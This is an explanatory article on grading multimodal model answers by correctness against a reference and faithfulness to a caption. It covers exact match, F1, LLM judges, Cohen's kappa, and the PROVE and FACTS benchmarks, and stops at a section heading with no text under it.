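# Correctness and faithfulness in grading model answers: checking claims against a caption when a reference answer is available

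## The two questions a grader can ask of one answer

Multimodal models take an image, a sound recording or a video together with a question, and reply in text. Researchers measure how well the models do this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, usually with correct answers written by the benchmark's makers. When the replies are free text, someone has to read and grade each one. Grading thousands of replies by hand is slow, so researchers often use another language model, called the judge.

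Often the judge cannot see or hear what the question is about. *MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026) tests audio models on 3,000 clips of music, sound and speech. The models hear the clips, but the judge only reads a description of each one, taken from the clip's source dataset. Depending on the dataset, the description is a human-written caption, a note by the person who uploaded the recording, a transcript of speech, or, for one collection of drum strokes, only metadata on the stroke and the tonic. Human graders sometimes work under the same limitation. For *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026), two graduate students rated 200 model-written descriptions of videos against reference captions, without access to the videos. This made their ratings comparable with the judge's, but where a caption was wrong, the students and the judge could easily both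 go wrong.

The grader has a question, a model's answer, and two texts to check the answer against. The caption describes the source image, sound or video. The reference answer, often a few words long, is the one the benchmark's makers consider right. The grader can ask whether the model's answer agrees with the reference answer, which is correctness, or whether the caption supports everything the model's answer claims, which is faithfulness. Some papers call faithfulness groundedness or truthfulness.

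*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) keeps the two apart for questions about documents: accuracy compares the answer with the reference answer, while faithfulness depends on the document alone, with the reference answer out of sight. The two scores don't have to use different texts, though. In *AudioCapBench* (2026), a test of audio captioning, the judge gives one mark out of ten for accuracy and another for hallucination, and reads the same reference captions for both. (A 10 for hallucination there means none at all, which is worth knowing before anyone averages the marks.)

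### One caption, four answers

Take a photograph with this caption: "A woman in a red apron slices bread at a wooden table while a cat watches from a chair." The question is what the woman is doing, and the reference answer is "slicing bread". Four models reply:

- "slicing bread"
- "slicing bread with a serrated knife while a dog watches from the chair"
- "she is at a wooden table with a cat nearby"
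- "kneading dough"

The grader judges faithfulness by checking the claims in an answer. A claim is a statement that the grader can check separately, and even a short answer may contain several. The answer that mentions the dog contains at least three: the woman is slicing bread, her knife is serrated, and a dog is watching from the chair.

The caption may support a claim, contradict it, or leave it unsettled, in which case the claim is absent. This division comes from natural language inference, the study of what follows from a given text (the premise), which uses the labels entailment, contradiction and neutral. The annotation guidelines in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) use entailment only for a statement that is "definitely true given the premise" and contradiction only for one that is definitely false. Neutral applies when the premise holds too little information to decide.

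Crowd workers made these judgements from captions long before language models did. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) showed about 2,500 workers the captions of photographs without the photographs. They asked the workers to write three new captions for each photo, one definitely true, one that might be true, and one definitely false. The instructions used a caption about two dogs running through a field as an example. "There are animals outdoors" is definitely true, a caption about puppies running to catch a stick might be true, and one about pets sitting on a couch is definitely false, because the dogs can't run and sit at once.

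Two sentences contradict each other only if they describe the same event or scene. Bowman and colleagues give the example of one sentence in which a boat sinks in the Pacific and another in which a boat sinks in the Atlantic, which conflict only if they are about the same sinking. They had both sentences describe a single photo, so that a worker could safely take "the dog" in one to be the dog in the other. The bread example needs the same assumption. The caption puts a cat on a chair, and the answer puts a dog on "the chair". On the natural reading, there is one chair with one animal on it, and the dog contradicts the caption. If a reader imagines a second chair that the caption doesn't mention, the caption no longer contradicts the claim, but it still doesn't support it.

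The serrated knife is a clearer case of a detail missing from the caption. People often slice bread with one, and the photograph may well show it, but we can't tell from the caption. *Grounded Textual Entailment* (2018) paired Bowman and colleagues' sentences with the original photographs, and a neutral sentence in the resulting collection can be either true or false of the picture.

We therefore need a separate term, factual correctness, for whether an answer's claims are true, regardless of whether the evidence mentions them. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the context given to a model dates the founding of Google to 2001, and the model answers 1998. The answer is factually correct but unfaithful to the context. Similarly, the mention of the knife could be factually correct and still count against faithfulness.

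With these terms the four answers fall into four different cells.

| | Faithful: the caption supports every claim | Unfaithful: at least one claim lacks support |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | "slicing bread" | "slicing bread with a serrated knife while a dog watches from the chair" |
| **Incorrect** | "she is at a wooden table with a cat nearby" | "kneading dough" |

The lower left cell requires a slightly generous reading, because "nearby" is inferred from a cat watching from a chair, but most readers would allow it. "Kneading dough" goes in the lower right because the woman can't do that while slicing bread.

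### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations

Many papers still use an older vocabulary from work on automatic summarization, where a hallucination is any part of the summary that the source document does not support. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) divides hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which misuse material in the document, and extrinsic ones, which add material that is not in it.

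One of their articles reports that Zac Goldsmith has won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and names Sadiq Khan as his likely rival. One system's summary called Khan "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which is an intrinsic hallucination because it wrongly combines a man and an office that both appear in the article. Another system dated the election to 2016, which is correct but extrinsic because the article doesn't give the date. The journalist's own summary also included "2016". Maynez and colleagues called such cases factual hallucinations and were willing to accept them if they improved the summary.

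True additions were rare, however. Three annotators read each of 2,500 pairs of article and summary, and found hallucinations in more than 70% of the single-sentence summaries. Most of these hallucinations were extrinsic, and over 90% of those were erroneous. The systems date from 2020, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. They still help explain why a grader might suspect an unsupported addition before knowing whether it is true.

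The two words have since shifted in meaning, and "intrinsic" has become narrower. For Maynez and colleagues, an intrinsic hallucination did not have to contradict the document. They counted "former London mayor" as one because the article does not confirm it. *On A Scale From 1 to 5* (Jing, Billa and Godbout, 2024) instead defines intrinsic hallucinations as facts that contradict the source and extrinsic ones as added facts that cannot be verified from the source. Its test sentence gives the charge for a booking as 1,078.84 Canadian dollars. Changing the figure to 899.50 makes an intrinsic error, and adding that the sum is roughly the price of a new iPhone 14 makes an extrinsic one. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) defines the terms in much the same way and stresses that a claim can be extrinsic without being false.

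*The Map of Misbelief* uses "extrinsic" in a different sense, for content that has no grounding in the model's training data. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) connects such shifts in definition to the move from specific tasks to open-ended generation, and notes that the choice of definition shapes what a benchmark measures. "Contradicted" and "absent" are safer words for a grader with a caption, provided the grader names the text that the claim contradicts or is absent from.

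### Why one score cannot stand for both

A grader who records only correctness gives both answers in the table's top row the same mark, even though one of them invents a dog. A grader who records only faithfulness gives the same mark to "slicing bread" and an irrelevant remark about the furniture. Averaging the two scores doesn't help much, because the answer with the dog and the remark about the furniture each get one half, for opposite faults. Requiring both is a reasonable pass mark, but then three of the four answers fail and the result doesn't show why.

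Real benchmarks contain both kinds of mismatch. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) grades responses to about 1,500 questions on images with two separate verdicts. The coverage verdict is for whether the response includes the essential facts from a list that human annotators wrote for the question. The no-contradiction verdict is for whether anything in the response conflicts with that list, with common knowledge or with the image. One response, describing a painted mural of letters, covered all four essential facts but placed the artist's signature in white text inside the mural, when the list had it in black below. As with the dog on the chair, the response earned full marks for coverage despite containing a false detail.

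The two scores also rank models differently. Among the late-2025 models in the comparison, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 scored almost the same on coverage (58.3% and 57.8%), but on no-contradiction GPT-5.1 scored 65.0% and Grok 4 scored 32.0%. No-contradiction is less strict than faithfulness, because a claim missing from the caption, such as the serrated knife, passes as long as it doesn't conflict with the caption. Requiring support for every claim could only lower the no-contradiction scores.

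The document part of the same suite shows the opposite mismatch. A user asks for the key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy according to a report, and the model replies that wind energy is good because it is renewable and clean "but it has some challenges too". The report supports everything in this reply, but the user learns almost nothing from it. Cheng and colleagues mark such responses as inaccurate because a model could otherwise raise its faithfulness score by leaving things out. An honest "I can't tell" belongs in the same cell of the table, since it makes no claim about the picture and gives no answer. Soi and colleagues object to scoring by correctness alone partly because it may penalize uncertainty while overlooking unsupported details in correct responses.

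The two scores do not always rise together, so the one that is easier to obtain is not a reliable substitute for the other. *Trust but Verify* (Prabhu, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) tested models that take images, measuring helpfulness as the share of the reference answer that a response recovers, and truthfulness as the share of the response that agrees with a very detailed caption or with the image itself. The correlation between the two, averaged across models, was only 0.03. GPT-4o was the most helpful model tested, while the simpler LLaVA-1.5 was the most truthful. Those models are old now, but newer ones show a similar split between their answers and their written reasoning. *SpatialChain* (Sousa, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on yes-or-no questions about the positions of objects, and a judge compared each model's reasoning with a scene graph, a structured list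 of the objects in the picture and how they relate. Six of the nine models got at least 79% of the questions right, but for four of those six, the judge marked the reasoning behind more than 39% of the correct answers as unfaithful.

"Faithfulness" has a second meaning in work on reasoning, which causes confusion. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), an explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the process by which the model reached its output. A caption can't be used to check this. Sousa and colleagues motivate their benchmark partly with this concern, but their judge compares the reasoning with the scene graph, so their figures measure whether the picture supports the reasoning, not whether the model used that reasoning to reach its answer.

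### Who needs which score

Faithfulness matters most when the reader has only the text. A blind person who has a model describe a photograph can't notice that it has called a cat a dog, so correctness alone is not enough. It is enough for someone who has a model count boxes in warehouse photos and uses only the number. Faithfulness may also be the only score available. The travel company where Jing and colleagues work generates summaries of customer-support conversations, and new conversations have no reference answers.

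Lawyers need answers that are both correct and faithful to their sources. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of AI tools for legal research, grades correct responses again for groundedness, meaning that their key propositions make valid references to relevant legal documents. A correct statement of the law that cites an inapplicable case counts as "misgrounded". This includes a response that faithfully reports a document the tool found, if the document comes from the wrong jurisdiction. The usual computer science definition is less strict and requires only that the supplied documents support the answer, so two studies that both report "groundedness" can disagree about the same answer.

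Developers have another reason to check the steps behind a correct answer. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* reports that small reasoning models often reach correct answers through steps that the supplied text does not support. When the researchers turned those steps into new problems, the models often answered incorrectly.

### Measuring agreement between graders

Whichever score a grader gives, another grader may give a different one, and the usual measure of how far two graders agree is Cohen's kappa. The plain percentage of matching verdicts flatters everybody. As McHugh (2012), in *Interrater reliability*, recounts, the statistician Jacob Cohen pointed out that raters who don't know the answer and merely guess will still agree some of the time. Kappa takes that share out:

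κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of items on which the two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater gives each verdict. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and negative values are possible.

Suppose a person and a judge each mark 100 answers as hallucinated or sound.

| | Judge: hallucinated | Judge: sound |
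|---|---|---|
| **Person: hallucinated** | 10 | 10 |
| **Person: sound** | 5 | 75 |

The person and the judge agree on 85 of the 100 answers, so pₒ is 0.85. The person flags 20% of the answers and the judge 15%, so by chance both would flag 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03 of them and both would pass 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68, which makes pₑ 0.71. Kappa is then 0.14 / 0.29, or about 0.48. A judge that passed every answer would agree with this person 80% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

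Kappa also cannot show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient, because it comes out the same if the person and the judge swap places. To find out, the grader needs to count the two kinds of error separately. If we take the person's verdicts as the truth, the judge's false positives are the sound answers it flagged as hallucinated, 5 out of 80, or about 6%. Its false negatives are the hallucinated answers it passed as sound, 10 out of 20, or half, even though the judge and the person agreed on 85% of all answers. Valjakka and colleagues report both rates beside kappa for this reason.

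The meaning of "false positive" depends on which verdict a paper treats as positive, and papers differ. Valjakka and colleagues treat a hallucination as the positive case. When Cheng and colleagues check their no-contradiction judge against human annotators, they treat the absence of a contradiction as positive, so their false positives are answers with contradictions that the judge missed.

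## Scoring the match with the reference, and what that score misses

A grader can avoid disagreements between judges about correctness by using a short program to compare the answer with the reference. The program takes almost no compute and always returns the same result for the same answer, but that result is often wrong.

### Exact match and word overlap

The strictest method is exact match. In the version that *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) describes, the program strips and lowercases both texts and passes the answer only if they are then identical. *MemLens* (2026), a benchmark of long-term memory, also uses a looser version, substring match, which passes any output that contains the reference answer.

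Word overlap gives a score between 0 and 1 instead of a verdict. Precision is the share of the answer's words that also appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. The usual score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

BLEU, from work on translation, and ROUGE, from work on summarization, are closely related metrics. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order.

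Take the woman in the red apron again, with "slicing bread" as the reference answer.

| Answer | Exact match | Substring match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "slicing bread" | pass | pass | 1.00 |
| "she is not slicing bread" | fail | pass | 0.57 |
| "slicing cake" | fail | fail | 0.50 |
| "slicing bread with a serrated knife while a dog watches from the chair" | fail | pass | 0.27 |
| "cutting a loaf" | fail | fail | 0.00 |

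Most people would accept "cutting a loaf", but F1 ranks it last and puts the flat denial, which nobody would accept, second. Real examples have similar problems. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) notes that "The early Polish state" scores zero against "Poland". *MagiC* (2025), a benchmark of visual reasoning, gives "tan" and "brown" as a pair that exact match treats as different. Substring match can instead accept wrong answers. If a model's output includes its reasoning, the reference answer may appear there by accident, even if the model concludes something else.

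Ye, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?*, counted how many acceptable answers string-based scoring rejects. They ran six models on six benchmarks of questions about images and collected about 37,000 answers that the official scorers had marked wrong. A language model judge, given only the text, then compared each answer with the reference. On ST-VQA, which asks about writing in photographs, the judge accepted between 28% and 48% of the four open-weight models' supposed errors, enough to raise their scores by 7.5 to 10.8 points. One of the rejected answers named the airline on a jet as "Air France", while the reference answer was "Airfrance". On a set of machine-written questions about charts, where most answers are numbers, the judge accepted at most 4% of the same models' errors.

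People reviewed 570 of these verdicts and agreed with 97.6% of the judge's acceptances, so most of the gap is real. The gap also matters more when a model makes few real mistakes. GPT-5.4 scored 95.5% on a sample of 200 questions about scanned documents, and the judge accepted seven of the nine answers that had been marked wrong. The sample is tiny, but a developer who studied those nine answers to learn what the model can't read would mostly find scoring mistakes.

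Correcting the errors affected scores more than rankings. Among the open-weight models, it swapped one pair of adjacent models on each of two benchmarks and left the order unchanged on the other four. On three benchmarks, though, the average correction was larger than the smallest gap between adjacent models, so a narrow lead there means little.

Some of the lost answers are easy to recover. Ye and colleagues tried trimming the models' answers, for example cutting "There are seven sources" down to the number, and separately tried accepting more forms of each reference. Accepting more forms recovered 1,767 answers without changing any correct verdict, about four times as many as trimming did. Both methods together recovered only 17% of the answers that the judge would have accepted. Most of the rest needed a method that can recognize paraphrase.

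Longer answers can also make these scores misleading. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) scored 171,228 answers from models that read retrieved passages before answering. As the models received more passages, their answers got longer, and exact match and F1 gradually fell while recall held steady. Judged by F1 alone, the models would have seemed to be getting worse. *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026) addresses this by simplifying every model's answers in the same way before computing F1.

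Exact match is still trustworthy when it passes an answer. The judge disagreed with it on 32% of those 171,228 answers, and in every case the judge accepted an answer that exact match had rejected. This makes exact match a good first filter. *Beyond Entity Recognition* (2026) passes identical answers immediately and sends only the rest to three language models, which decide by majority vote.

### A judge that compares meanings

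Grading an answer is much easier with a reference answer, because the judge only has to decide whether two answers to the same question mean the same thing. Without a reference, the judge has to work out whether the answer is right, which may be as hard as answering the question.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) compares grading with and without a reference answer on competition mathematics, where a rule-based checker can supply the true verdicts. It measures agreement with those verdicts using Scott's π, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, reached 0.72 without the reference and 0.98 with it. A model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 with the reference. On science and general-knowledge questions, where people supplied the verdicts, more than 80% of the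 errors that the strongest judges made without a reference came from accepting wrong answers.

These results hold for questions with a single correct answer, paraphrases aside. Chandak and colleagues discarded more than half of their questions because, without the multiple-choice options, the questions didn't have a single correct answer. Questions about pictures often don't either. If the reference answer says the woman in the apron is "slicing bread", then "standing at a table" may also be true, but a judge that only compares meanings should reject it because it doesn't mean the same thing. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could fool the judge by being vague or by giving several answers at once.

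### Partial answers and refusals

Some references have several parts. *FATHOMS-RAG* (Hildebrand, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) scores an answer by the share of required phrases that appear in it. For a question about the three most common additive primary colours, the required phrases are "red", "green" and "blue", so "red and green" scores two thirds. If a question has several acceptable answers, the best match counts. *Describe Anything Model for Visual Question Answering on Text-rich Images* (2025) uses the same fraction but has a judge decide whether each part matches, so synonyms count.

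Neither fraction falls if the model adds a fourth colour. *ListQA* (2026), which tests models on questions whose answers are lists, prevents this by pairing each predicted item with at most one reference item and marking the unpaired ones incorrect. A model that gives four book titles, three of them on the reference list, has a precision of 3/4, so padding the list lowers precision.

Other schemes ask the judge for a grade. *VLZip* (2026) has a scale from 0 to 10, on which a partially correct but clearly incomplete answer gets a 6. Ragas, an open-source library for testing systems that answer from retrieved documents, has a coarser answer-accuracy metric, which Ragas' *Nvidia Metrics* page explains. Two prompts each ask a judge for a rating of 0, 2 or 4, where 4 means full agreement with the reference, 2 partial agreement and 0 none. The second prompt swaps the response and the reference,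 because a judge's rating can depend on which text comes first. The score is the average of the two ratings after dividing each by 4:

answer accuracy = ½ × (S₁/4 + S₂/4)

If one of the ratings is unusable, the other stands alone.

The wording of the prompts affects the score more than this simple formula suggests. PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.llm.models.llm_judge* contains a version of the two prompts, adapted from a system by Gilberto Titericz of NVIDIA. The first gives a 2 to an answer that is partially contained in the reference and almost equivalent to it. The second gives a 0 to anything "inaccurate, incomplete, or unrelated". It also swaps the two texts, putting the model's answer under "Reference Answer" and the real reference under "User Answer". If the model's answer is the one about the knife and the dog, a judge that follows the second prompt literally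 will mark down "slicing bread" as incomplete because it mentions neither. Extra detail in the model's answer can therefore lower the score as much as missing detail, and the average doesn't show which of the two happened.

The metric still tracks human grading fairly well. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, had people grade 1,994 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1, and half of the 54 models they tried as judges agreed with the people about as well as the people agreed with one another. Ragas also offers another metric, answer correctness, that splits the response and the reference into separate statements and classifies them. It takes three calls to a model instead of two, but the grader can see which statement was wrong. In the example on Ragas' *Answer Correctness* page, the reference is that Einstein was born in Germany in 1879, and an answer with the right year but Spain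 as the country scores low.

Refusals are harder to place on these scales. Most matching schemes treat "I can't tell" as a wrong answer, so a model can only gain by guessing. Cheng and colleagues avoid this in the part of the FACTS suite that tests models on factual questions without any documents. Their judge marks each response correct, incorrect, not attempted or, if the judge is unsure, unknown. They report accuracy both on all questions and on those the model attempted. OpenAI's o3 declined to answer 1.9% of the questions and GPT-5 declined 13.3%. On all questions, o3 scored 57.0%, slightly above GPT-5's 55.7%, but on attempted questions o3 scored 58.2% and GPT-5 scored 64.3%.

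MemLens similarly separates the share of answerable questions that a model attempts from its accuracy on those attempts. Hildebrand and colleagues count a response as a hallucination if it is not a refusal and misses even one required phrase, so "red and green" counts as a hallucination although both colours are right. A refusal can also be the correct answer. In *Where Does the Answer Come From?* (2026), a benchmark of questions about driving scenes, the judge passes a response that reports insufficient evidence if the reference does the same and the image doesn't contradict it.

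### Extra detail

These methods give very different results for answers with extra detail, such as the one with the knife and the dog. That answer fails exact match, passes substring match and scores 0.27 on F1. The judge in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* would pass it, because its instructions are to accept any answer that contains the reference answer. On VLZip's scale it could earn a 9, which is for responses that include the whole reference and add "minor, non-contradictory details". Ragas' answer accuracy would probably give it a middling score.

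If the answer mentioned a cat instead of a dog, the detail would be true, because the caption says that a cat was watching from a chair. But the reference answer mentions neither animal, so it gives no basis for changing any of the scores. A grader can penalize all extra detail or forgive all of it, but it needs more evidence than the reference answer to penalize only the false details.

*Where Does the Answer Come From?* shows the judge a camera image along with the reference. If the answer matches the reference but the image clearly doesn't support it, the judge marks it incorrect. This catches some unsupported answers, but an "incorrect" verdict doesn't show whether the answer failed to match the reference or lacked support in the image.

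### How PROVE scores one answer twice

Prabhu and colleagues separate the two questions in their benchmark, PROVE, presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025. They criticize earlier benchmarks for giving the judge too little information. In their example, a picture shows four labradoodle puppies, but the judge has only a short caption about four puppies on a light blue rug. A model that answers "There are four labradoodle puppies" gets 1 out of 5 because the caption doesn't specify the breed.

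PROVE uses much longer captions. Its 5,000 images come from the DOCCI dataset, whose human-written captions average 136 words. A language model turned each caption into a scene graph of small facts called tuples. A tuple names an entity (puppy), gives an entity an attribute (puppy, breed: labradoodle), or relates two entities (puppy, on, rug). The average graph has about 41 tuples.

GPT-4o then wrote 10 to 15 questions with answers for each image, and a short program for each question that looks up the answer in the graph. Prabhu and colleagues threw out a question if its program crashed (18.3% of cases) or returned a different answer (9.8%), then removed about half of the rest for being trivial, ambiguous, repetitive or otherwise poor. This left 10,600 questions. When people checked a sample of 170, they judged 98.2% of the answers correct.

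To grade a response, another language model breaks the response and the reference answer into tuples as well. Write g(R) for the graph of the response, g(A) for the reference answer, g(Q) for the question and g(C) for the caption. Let s(t, G) be the highest similarity between a tuple t and any tuple in a graph G. The program measures similarity by turning each tuple into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for its meaning, and comparing the lists. The first score is helpfulness:

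helpfulness = |{t in g(A) − g(Q) : s(t, g(R)) > 0.75}| / |g(A) − g(Q)|

This is the share of the reference answer's facts that the response recovers. The subtraction removes facts that the question already contains, so that a model gets no credit for repeating them. The second score is truthfulness:

truthfulness = |{t in g(R) : max(s(t, g(C)), p(I, t)) > 0.75}| / |g(R)|

This is the share of the response's own facts that are supported. The term p(I, t) is the output of Grounding DINO, a separate vision model that estimates whether the image I supports the tuple t. A fact counts as supported if its score against either the caption or the image is above 0.75.

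In the puppy example, the question is how many puppies there are. The reference answer gives the puppies and their number, but the question already mentions the puppies, so only the number counts toward helpfulness. The response includes it and scores 100%. The response contains three facts: there are puppies, there are four of them, and they are labradoodles. The long caption supports all three, so truthfulness is also 100%. If the response had also mentioned a kitten, helpfulness would stay at 100% and truthfulness would drop to 75%, provided that the image model didn't detect one too.

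The truthfulness score doesn't distinguish contradicted claims from claims that are never mentioned, since both lack support. A claim needs support from only one source, the caption or the image model, so it can count as supported even when the caption contradicts it.

The 0.75 threshold also depends on similarity between embeddings, which seems to work poorly for numbers. When the reference answer gave five stripes on a wall, GPT-4o's answer of four scored 78.4 on helpfulness, and another model's answer of three scored 74.8. For a pocket watch showing 8:30, GPT-4o's "approximately 10:10" scored 73.7. The answer "A birdhouse is located on the tree" scored only 46.8, because the reference describes a small wooden structure like a hut without a front wall. These example scores look like average similarities from before the threshold is applied. The threshold may remove some of the undeserved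 credit, but wrong answers this close to 0.75 are hard for it to separate from correct ones.

### What PROVE found

Prabhu and colleagues tested twelve models that were current in 2024. Five of them show the pattern.

| Model | Helpfulness (%) | Truthfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.9 | 85.7 |
| InternVL2 26B | 54.6 | 82.2 |
| InternVL2 2B | 52.2 | 83.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 50.5 | 87.3 |
| Qwen2-VL 2B | 45.7 | 82.8 |

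Of the twelve models, GPT-4o scored highest on helpfulness, and the older, much smaller LLaVA-1.5 7B scored highest on truthfulness. The largest InternVL2 scored about 2.5 points higher than the smallest on helpfulness but about 1.4 points lower on truthfulness. LLaVA's lead over GPT-4o on truthfulness was one point on narrow questions, such as the colour of a bicycle, and 2.6 points on requests for a description, where a model has more room to add details.

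The correlation between the helpfulness and truthfulness scores across the twelve models was only 0.1 in the conference version (the 0.03 given earlier comes from the 2024 version). Prabhu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between helpfulness and truthfulness, but a trade-off would produce a negative correlation, and 0.1 with twelve models is hard to tell from zero. The figure also depends heavily on Qwen2-VL 2B, which was the least helpful model and the second least truthful. Without it, the published averages give a correlation of about −0.25. The safer conclusion is that helpfulness barely predicted truthfulness in these models.

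### How well the two scores agree with people

To test the scores, Prabhu and colleagues asked people to rate responses from four of the models. The raters marked each response as helpful or not, and as fully true, partially false or fully false. The researchers then compared these ratings with PROVE's scores and with the scores of three language models acting as judges.

| Grader | Correlation with people: helpfulness | Correlation with people: truthfulness |
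|---|---|---|
| PROVE | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Prometheus-2 7B | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 0.41 | 0.20 |

PROVE did much better than all three judges, but they were small models even in 2024, so the comparison doesn't show that PROVE would beat a strong judge now. The drop from the first column to the second is more informative, because it occurs for every grader, including PROVE. Comparing a response with a reference answer is a small, well-defined task, while checking everything a response claims about a picture requires evidence about the whole picture, which no caption fully provides.

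Prabhu and colleagues looked into the weaker score and found that PROVE overestimated truthfulness by 11% on average, mainly because the image model accepted claims it shouldn't have. When they dropped the image model and relied on the caption alone, the score underestimated truthfulness by 15%, and its correlation with human judgments fell from 0.57 to 0.39. Replacing Grounding DINO with another vision model, OFA, also lowered the correlation, to 0.45.

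Even with captions averaging 136 words, the models' answers contained enough true details missing from the captions to push the score well below the human ratings. Most graders use much shorter captions and would presumably underestimate truthfulness by more, unless they handle missing details some other way. With the image check, the score overestimated truthfulness instead, by a somewhat smaller amount. The check still improved the score, because the new score tracked human ratings more closely.

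### Two verdicts in the FACTS suite

The multimodal part of Google DeepMind's December 2025 FACTS suite uses coverage and no-contradiction verdicts that resemble PROVE's two scores, but its rules differ in several ways.

| | PROVE | FACTS Multimodal |
|---|---|---|
| Covering the reference | Share of the reference answer's facts recovered | Pass or fail on the essential facts |
| False claims | Share of the response's facts with support | Fail if any claim contradicts the evidence |
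| Claim that the evidence doesn't settle | Counts against the response | Passes |
| Evidence for checking claims | Long caption and image | List of facts, common knowledge and image |
| Who decides | Embeddings and a vision model | A language model |
| Combined score | Average of the two scores | Share of responses that pass both |

FACTS divides its list of facts into essential and non-essential ones. For a question about what a locomotive is and when it was introduced, the essential facts are its name and the year 1949. The non-essential facts include the number painted on the front and the sunny weather. A response can leave these out without penalty, but it fails the no-contradiction verdict if it gets one of them wrong. The judge caught the misplaced signature on the mural by checking it against a non-essential fact. Including non-essential facts gives the judge more evidence for finding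 false claims without requiring every response to mention them.

Truthfulness in PROVE ranged from 82% to 87%, whereas the best model in FACTS passed the no-contradiction verdict only 65% of the time. PROVE scores individual claims and FACTS scores whole responses, so one false claim lowers the score much more in FACTS, and the gap doesn't show that models got worse between 2024 and 2025. If a response makes eight claims and each has an 85% chance of being sound, independently of the others, the chance that all eight are sound is 27%.

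Cheng and colleagues also compared their judge with people. For coverage, the share of facts the judge marked as supported had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the share people marked. The no-contradiction judge caught 78% of the contradictions that people had marked, but people agreed with only 63% of the ones it flagged. Differences of a few points between models therefore deserve some caution.

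A response counts as accurate only if it passes both verdicts, so subtraction gives the share of responses in each of the four pass/fail combinations.

| Model | Passes both | Covers the essentials but contradicts | No contradiction but incomplete | Fails both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.9% | 20.8% | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| GPT-5 | 44.1% | 15.8% | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 22.9% | 11.9% | 26.0% |
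| Grok 4 | 25.7% | 32.1% | 6.3% | 35.9% |

A grader who scored only coverage would have passed every response in the first two columns. For Grok 4, more than half of those responses contained a contradiction. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 have similar totals in the first column, but Gemini's responses more often contain something false, while GPT-5's more often leave something out.

The two verdicts are correlated, however. If they were independent, about 40% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses would have passed both, but 47% did. One likely reason is that a wrong answer to the main question often fails both verdicts. For example, when asked for the genus of a butterfly, one model answered *Thymelicus*, but the only essential fact was that the genus was *Racta*. The answer both missed that fact and contradicted it.

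## Deciding what counts as an unsupported claim

When the evidence neither supports nor contradicts a claim, PROVE counts the claim against the response and FACTS does not. Before picking a judge or writing a prompt, anyone designing a grader has to decide whether a claim is a hallucination whenever the evidence fails to support it, or only when the claim is false or the evidence contradicts it.

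Researchers use the word "hallucination" for different things, so the word alone doesn't define an unsupported claim. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers with the word in their titles from five major conferences. Only 35% of the papers reserved it for errors that the model states with confidence, the definition Kim and colleagues recommend.

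### Two criteria and four cases

Valjakka and colleagues put the choice into symbols. They studied general-knowledge questions with short reference answers and no images, but the definitions work for any kind of evidence. Let a be a model's answer, R the set of reference answers and c a single claim. R ⊨ c means that the reference gives enough evidence for the claim, R ⊭ c that it doesn't, and R ⊨ ¬c that it contradicts the claim. The two criteria are:

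y_faith(a, R) = 1[∃c ∈ claims(a) : R ⊭ c]

y_fact(a, R) = 1[∃c ∈ claims(a) : R ⊨ ¬c ∨ (verifiable(c) ∧ ¬true(c))]

Each formula equals 1, meaning "hallucinated", if the condition in the square brackets holds, and 0 otherwise. Under the faithfulness criterion, an answer counts as hallucinated if it contains at least one claim that the reference doesn't support. Under the factual-correctness criterion, it counts as hallucinated only if it contains a claim that the reference contradicts, or a specific claim, such as a date or a name, that is false.

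One question in the study is which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference answer is "Melbourne". The table gives an invented answer for each of the four cases that Valjakka and colleagues distinguish.

| Case | Answer | Faithfulness criterion | Factual-correctness criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer alone | "Melbourne" | sound | sound |
| Correct answer, false addition | "Melbourne, the capital of Queensland" | hallucinated | hallucinated |
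| Wrong answer | "Sydney" | hallucinated | hallucinated |
| Correct answer, true addition | "Melbourne, the capital of Victoria" | hallucinated | sound |

In the table, the two criteria give different results only in the last row, but they also differ on a few answers outside it. For example, "Melbourne, a lovely city" fails the faithfulness criterion but passes the other one, because "lovely" is not a specific, checkable fact.

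If the reference is true, the two criteria can disagree in only one direction. A reference can't support a claim it contradicts, and a true reference can't support a false claim, so any answer that fails the factual-correctness criterion also fails the faithfulness criterion. If a benchmark is meant to measure factual correctness but its judge applies the faithfulness criterion perfectly, the judge's only errors will be false positives, where it marks factually correct answers as hallucinations.

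### Seven judges and 900 answers

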